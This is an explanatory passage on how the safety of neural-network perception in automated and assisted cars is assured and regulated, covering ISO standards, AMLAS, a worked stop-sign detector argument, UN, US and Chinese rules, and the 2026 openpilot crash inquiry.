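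*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) searches directly for perception errors that make the whole system unsafe. The method starts with a simple model of the perception network and a controller designed for that model. It then searches for simulated runs in which the complete system, including the real network, violates a safety property. It adds the perception errors from those runs to the model and designs a new controller to withstand them. Repeating these steps produced safe controllers for lane keeping and automatic braking in simulation, along with a model of the network that engineers can read.

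This approach counts an error that occurs once in a million images as soon as the search finds it, because it doesn't rely on average error rates. The results still depend on the search and the simulator. If the network responds differently to simulated fog than to real fog, the stand-in will lack the errors that real fog causes. A controller that withstands every error presented to it may also be too cautious to be useful, since staying parked is the only safe response to a network that might miss anything.

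### Can the driver be the fallback?

Many cars on sale use the driver as the fallback, whereas the Simplex design uses a verified controller. The driver is an attractive fallback because people handle situations that no engineer listed and do not share the network's blind spots. But a fallback must respond every time within a known period, and nobody can verify that a driver will.

People find it hard to stay attentive while overseeing a machine that rarely requires intervention. Training doesn't fully solve this. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had an operator at the wheel whose job was to step in. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute studied how people react when an automated car makes an evasive manoeuvre. After only a brief period in the car, most participants trusted it enough not to intervene, and those who did intervene did so safely.

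Not intervening was reasonable if the manoeuvre was correct, and taking the wheel from a car that is swerving around an obstacle could be dangerous. The result is more worrying when a car swerves because its network has detected something that isn't there. A driver who has learned to leave such manoeuvres to the car may not intervene then either, though the study does not establish how often this would happen.

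Better software can make a supervised car crash more often if it leads the driver to pay less attention. In the earlier example, the software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the driver corrects all but one, so the car crashes once. If an update cuts the mistakes to 100, but the driver relaxes and fails to correct one in 50, the car crashes twice in the same distance.

How well a driver can serve as the fallback also depends on whether the car detects its own failure. At Level 3, the driver responds to a request to take over, which the system issues only if it recognises that it has reached a limit. If a network wrongly outputs "empty road" with high confidence, the system issues no request, and a driver who is reading has no reason to look up. At Level 2, the driver is supposed to notice the error unaided. In the emergency-braking example, the brakes must take effect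 within 1.3 seconds of the pedestrian coming into range, which is little time even for someone watching the road. In the low-visibility crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system gave its alert immediately before impact or not at all.

An alert system like Safe-SCAD's can rouse a driver whose attention is gradually drifting, and *DeepTake* suggests that a car could use the predictions to issue takeover requests earlier to drivers who need more time. Neither measure helps when the network that monitors the road makes an undetected error, because the car then has no reason to request a takeover. The alert system also relies on a learned component to judge whether the driver is ready to take over, and that component will sometimes classify an inattentive driver as attentive. If the driver does not respond, more alerts are of little use, and the car needs a way to stop safely by itself.

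## What safety standards and regulators require

Standards describe how to design a car and how to argue that it is safe, but none of the main ones sets a maximum error rate for a perception network. Following a standard is normally voluntary, although a customer may require it in a contract and a court may treat it as a sign of proper care. Regulations are binding, and those for driving systems mostly apply to the whole car.

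### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the automotive standard for electrical and electronic systems, covers harm caused by malfunctions. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm would be (up to 3), how often the situation arises (up to 4) and how hard the harm would be for people to avoid (up to 3). These ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which determines how strictly engineers must work. If no rating is zero, their sum gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough.

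Suppose a fault could steer a car into oncoming traffic on an ordinary drive. If it gets the highest rating on all three counts, the total is 10 and the level is D. If the engineers judge that at least 90% of drivers would steer back in time, the last rating falls to 2 and the level to C.

At level D, the target for random hardware faults is fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. The standard sets no such target for software and instead lists methods, such as reviews and coverage tests, many of which do not suit a learned component. This approach assumes that a part becomes dangerous when it departs from its specification, but a network that works as its developers built it can still mistake a seam in the asphalt for a lane line.

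ISO 21448 covers that case under functional insufficiencies, shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is something in the driving scene that makes such a shortfall produce hazardous behaviour. In the lane-keeping example, the insufficiency is the network's inability to tell a seam from a line, and the triggering condition is worn paint near a seam.

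Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown, and hazardous or harmless. They reduce known hazards by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain, and search for unknown ones by testing. The maker decides how much risk may remain and how much testing is enough to show that the risk is within that limit. A maker that promises a death rate no higher than human drivers' would need the hundreds of millions of test miles calculated earlier, unless it has other evidence.

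### Documents for learned components and automated vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a committee to list detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low. Makers must therefore write an assurance argument for each project. The document provides a model of how errors arise and a safety lifecycle that runs from requirements through data, design and testing to monitoring and retraining. It leaves vehicle hazard analysis to the other standards.

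Unlike ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that does not sense the road, such as software that tunes an engine. It focuses on machine learning in general and does not cover deep neural networks in detail. ISO already lists it for revision.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method that the University of York published in 2021. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, developers fill in a template argument that shows which claims need evidence, but they still have to judge whether their evidence is enough.

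UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083:2025 address the whole automated vehicle. UL 4600 lists many topics that the assurance case must cover, and requires the maker to track safety indicators after release. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems, with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

| Document | What it addresses | What the maker decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | The hazard ratings, including how well people can react |
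| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as built | The acceptable remaining risk and the amount of testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in a car | The performance targets, measures and data |
| AMLAS | The argument for one learned component | Whether the evidence for each claim is enough |
| UL 4600 | The assurance case for a vehicle without human supervision | The acceptable risk and the limits for its indicators |
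| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | The safety targets and the mix of tests |

### A stop-sign detector from hazard to argument

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, published by the British standards body BSI in January 2025. It follows a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle in Britain. Richard Hawkins of the University of York, who also led the work on AMLAS, wrote it.

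The hazard is that the car drives past a stop sign. A safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins does not specify that number. Dividing it by the number of stop signs the car is expected to encounter in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera records each sign many times, engineers work out how many frames the network must detect it in. They also use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to calculate how far away detection must begin. For example, a car at 72 km/h that brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared needs 80 m to stop.

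The result is three safety requirements for the network:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none with a probability above 99% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The second requirement exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A detector that barely met this requirement could still report a false sign every 100 frames, or about every three seconds at 30 frames a second. The software that processes its detections would have to ignore any that last for a single frame.

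Hawkins then converts all three requirements into one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. As with the corruption benchmarks, this score combines missed signs, false signs and badly placed boxes, so a good result on one can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins requires developers to justify 0.90 as high enough to satisfy the original requirements. The score must also hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.

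The data requirements follow from these. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show signs found on British roads, and have boxes that enclose the whole sign. The dataset must contain equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. The listed levels make 1,728 combinations, so with 43 classes of sign there would be about 74,000 cases to cover, but the dataset has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, and the developers merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class, but many of the remaining cases would still have hardly any images.

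The images also come from Germany and were taken with a different camera. The developers check that the camera is comparable and remove signs that Britain does not use, but the images still lack British signs that do not appear on German roads. Too few images show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple formulas for fog. As described earlier, results in simulated fog have been a poor guide to results in real fog, so the developers need separate evidence to justify using synthetic images.

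The developers start training from a network used in an autonomous truck, produce many candidates and choose the one that best balances missed signs against false detections. People outside the development team assemble the verification images and add combinations known to be difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The network must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. In the test, it kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert this setting into metres of visibility and reports no measurements of human drivers, so the test does not yet show whether the network meets this requirement.

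The finished argument links the hazard, the requirements, the data, the choice of network and the test results. An assessor can follow it and find the weak steps, which would be impossible if the maker supplied only the weights and a score.

### Ten misses in a row

One weak step is in the first requirement. A network that meets it may miss 5% of frames, which seems harmless because the car sees each sign so many times. Suppose the car overlooks a sign only if the network misses it in ten frames in a row. If every miss were independent of the others, the probability would be

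$$0.05^{10}\approx 10^{-13}$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. But misses can persist, as in the earlier pedestrian example. A network that misses one sign in 20 in every frame, perhaps because of a sticker or a low sun behind it, and always detects the others also meets the 95% requirement. Its probability of ten misses in a row is 5%.

For a car that meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, the first figure means missing one sign in about 50 trillion miles, and the second means missing ten every 1,000 miles, yet both networks pass the same test. Hawkins is right to start from the probability of missing a whole sign, but a requirement for single frames ensures that this probability is low enough only with a further assumption about how misses cluster.

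Developers could instead set a requirement for whole signs, such as overlooking at most one in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, they would then need a much larger test, with about 30,000 different stop signs and none overlooked. A car travelling at 72 km/h records 120 frames in the four seconds it takes to cover the last 80 m, but these count as one trial because they show the same sign under nearly the same conditions. If the developers' 52,000 images covered the 43 classes equally, about 1,200 would show stop signs.

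### Approval before sale under the UN regulations

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under regulations that the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, in which the car drives itself on suitable roads until it requests a takeover. It contains some firm numbers. In its original text, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead of it if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

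$$\frac{v}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react and then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. A car that took half a second to react would fail unless it braked harder. The examiner doesn't need to know anything about the network to find this out, but the result covers only the cut-ins that the examiner stages.

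Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as eye movement or use of the controls within the last 30 seconds. After a takeover request, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers supervised systems at Level 2. It is deliberately neutral about technology, so its requirements apply to both neural networks and hand-written rules. Its wording allows for unpredictability. "Shall" means the system must meet the requirement in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for disturbances that may prevent success, and applies to avoiding a collision that the system has detected. "Shall be designed to" applies where tests are not enough and the authority must examine the design. If a system misses one of the softer requirements during the assessment,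 the maker has to explain why and show that the system is still free of unreasonable risk.

Before approval, the maker submits a description of the system, its operating limits and its safety concept. The authority audits the maker's safety management and its analysis of hazards, including situations in which a system without faults interprets its surroundings incorrectly. It also tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the system cannot detect one of its own limits, such as a certain density of fog, the maker must justify why this does not make the system unsafe. The authority simulates at least one unit failing, but the regulation excludes tests of several simultaneous failures, so these tests would not reveal the shared causes that can disable a camera and a lidar together.

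Driver monitoring has precise limits. In the original text, a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond to a driver who looks away from the road no later than this:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tells the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Makes the warning stronger, with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control at once |
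| 18 seconds | Begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

At 108 km/h, the car travels 150 m before the first warning has to appear and 540 m before it has to begin to stop. The emergency-braking example left 1.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, so these rules can correct a habit of inattention but can't ensure that a driver notices a sudden error. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is watching the road but thinking of something else.

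After approval, makers must report crashes that cause an injury needing medical treatment or set off an airbag, if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. At least once a year, they must report the distance driven with the system and how many times it shut itself down or stopped the car for an unresponsive driver, with a separate count for each. The authority can use the distance to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's published papers on Tesla's low-visibility crashes don't give the mileage needed to do this.

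### Updates and the new regulation for automated driving

An approval applies to identified software. Under Regulation 171, the maker must notify the authority of every change to the approved vehicle type, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval, order more tests or require a new approval. Regulation 156 adds requirements for the maker's update process. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a UN document on AI in cars under which a retrained network counts as a new system version and needs fresh validation and assessment before the maker sends it to cars.

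The authority can treat a change as a mere revision if it seems unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects. This is hard to judge after a network is retrained, because a description of the change does not show negative flips (cases that only the old network got right). The authority therefore has to rely on the maker's tests of both versions.

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems that do all the driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with other systems, including the United States, can also use. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, makers need an audited safety management system, credible test tools and continuous monitoring after release. They must also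 show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

These rules contain few firm numbers. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record the co-chair of the group that drafted them saying that they rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation sets no single performance measure. What counts as sufficient evidence therefore depends heavily on guidance, which was still in draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

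The regulation for type approval, numbered 185 in draft, was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Further amendments are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

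### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority examines a driving network before sale. NHTSA learns of possible defects from owners' complaints and from crash reports, which its Standing General Order requires from companies with automated or Level 2 systems. It usually begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis, as it did when investigating how Tesla's system performs in low visibility. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it.

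Carmakers can update cars' software remotely without permission, but an update that repairs a safety defect counts as a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars through a software update meant to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Four months later NHTSA opened another inquiry to determine whether the change was sufficient. No federal standard sets limits for driver monitoring like those in Regulation 171, so the agency had to treat the matter as a possible defect.

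The inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas shows that a regulator can close a case based on complaint counts and how the cars behave when they brake. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars after owners reported cars slowing down for no reason. It closed the case on 2 July 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had 300 reports when it opened the case, then counted 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. The agency also found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not lose enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision.

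The drop is large, and 19 reports a year is one for every 37,000 cars. Incidents may have fallen less than complaints did, if some owners got used to the braking or stopped reporting it. Still, the agency did not need to know why the software had braked in order to judge that the hazard was low.

The complaints also cannot show the side effects of the repair. A developer can reduce false braking by making the car wait for higher confidence before it brakes, which may make it miss more real obstacles. Owners notice when a car brakes for nothing, but they rarely notice that the system missed an obstacle if they were already braking themselves.

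### The openpilot crashes

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai. Owners fix a device costing about $999 to the windscreen and connect it to the car's electronics, so that openpilot can steer and, in some models, control the speed. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the inquiry covers about 30,000 devices. In five crashes, cars with such a device hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured another 11.

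In February 2026 a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in a lane in Louisiana with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota's driver-assistance device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). Anyone can download and change the code. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) reports that modified versions bypass some of the official safety limits. It also reports that openpilot works on any road at set speeds up to 90 miles per hour but does not recognise traffic lights or stop signs.

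NHTSA's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. Comma.ai warns that a stationary vehicle in the lane can affect openpilot's performance, and it deliberately limits how hard the software can brake. Failing to detect a vehicle is different from failing to respond to it, since a car could have detected the police car in time and still hit it because it braked too gently. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026) points out that a device being switched on doesn't prove openpilot was in control, because the car's own systems may have been steering or braking.

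The carmaker's certificate covers the Toyota as it left the factory, but the owner later added the device and modified software. Nobody had to show before the crash that this combination was safe. Regulation 171 requires makers to guard against unauthorised changes to their software, which is hard to reconcile with a product whose code anyone may alter. The driver is the fallback here too. Comma.ai uses a camera to monitor the driver and tells users to be ready to take over at all times, but Lambert notes that it also advertised "hands free driving for the car you already have".

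### Permission and filing in China

China, like Europe, requires makers to get approval for a type of vehicle before selling it, and it also has a recall system. More than 60% of new cars there have advanced driver assistance (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*).

Rules for assisted driving tightened in 2025. In February, the industry ministry and the market regulator told makers to test these systems fully, monitor whether drivers are attentive and file software updates with the authorities before releasing them. Makers may not use an update to hide a defect that calls for a recall. In September, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, meant to apply from 2027. It combines track tests, road tests and a review of the maker's documents, and it requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze.

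A separate mandatory standard will cover Levels 3 and 4 in China. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will build on the UN rules, with more detailed technical requirements and more user training to prevent misuse. The drafters had finished it by June 2026, and it was going through approval. Because it includes standard test scenarios, it would rely somewhat more on fixed tests than the UN rules do.

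The regimes differ most in when they demand evidence:

| | UN Regulation 171 | United States | China, assisted driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Documents, audit, track and road tests | The maker's own certificate of compliance with existing standards | Permission to sell, with tests by the maker and stricter tests in the draft standard |
| After sale | Crash notices and yearly reports with mileage | Crash reports, complaints, investigation and recall | Supervision and recall |
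| Software updates | The authority decides whether to test or approve again | No permission needed, but repairing a safety defect is a recall | Filing before release |
| Driver monitoring | Hands and eyes, with time limits | No federal limits; NHTSA can treat weak monitoring as a defect | Required, with hands and gaze in the draft standard |

None of the three requires the maker to prove a bound on the network's output or explain its weights. The authority gets evidence about the network as part of its evidence about the car, which comes from tests, the maker's documents or crashes.

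### Thresholds or arguments

The cut-in formula in Regulation 157 sets the same limit for every maker, and anyone with a test track can check whether a car meets it. Draft Regulation 185 mostly requires the maker to argue that its system is safe. Safety engineers have disagreed for years about which approach protects people better.

Critics worry that makers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection to safety cases in 2011. Critics often cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, which killed 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A fixed limit leaves makers less room for argument and lets the public compare them.

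Supporters of safety arguments reply that a threshold covers only what somebody thought to measure. The stop-sign detector can reach 95% and still miss one sign in 20, and a car can pass every cut-in test yet be unable to recognise a police car parked across its lane. Makers can also tune a system to a published test. The reasons for choosing a threshold, such as 95% of frames within 80 m, are also an argument, whether or not anyone writes them down.

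Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, is meant to counter the bias that Leveson describes. Its users record doubts about the claims, evidence or reasoning, called defeaters, as part of the case. They must then refute each defeater with evidence, change the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk small enough to tolerate. The case is not finished while a serious defeater is unanswered. Bloomfield and Rushby want the justification to be strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision.

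For the stop-sign detector, an obvious defeater is that consecutive misses may share a cause. The team could not leave the figure of 1 in 10 trillion in the case without answering this defeater. It could refute the defeater by measuring how long runs of misses last on real signs, change the requirement from frames to whole signs, or show that a map with the position of each stop sign makes the remaining risk acceptable.

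The method also includes a way to judge how useful a piece of evidence is. If $E$ is a test result and $C$ the claim it should support, one measure of its weight is

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

Suppose the claim is that the detector almost never misses a whole sign. A good detector might pass the 95% frame test with a probability of 0.99, and one with clustered misses might pass with a probability of 0.90. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so passing is very weak evidence for the claim. If the good detector passes a test of whole signs with a probability of 0.95 and the bad one with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 19. These probabilities are invented, and the team would have to estimate real ones, but even rough estimates would show that the frame test is the wrong test for this claim.

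Assurance 2.0 still depends on someone thinking of each doubt. If nobody on the team imagines a person carrying a mirror, the assurance argument will have no defeater about mirrors. A manufacturer in a hurry also has a reason to declare a defeater refuted too soon. Thresholds for a few well-understood dangers, such as cut-ins and inattentive drivers, guard against such premature claims, so regulators have good reason to keep them alongside the argument.

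Outsiders could help with the first problem if they could read the safety case, but under Regulation 171 the maker keeps the detailed hazard analysis confidential and shows it only to the authority. A researcher who suspects that a detector's misses share a cause cannot check whether the maker considered that possibility.
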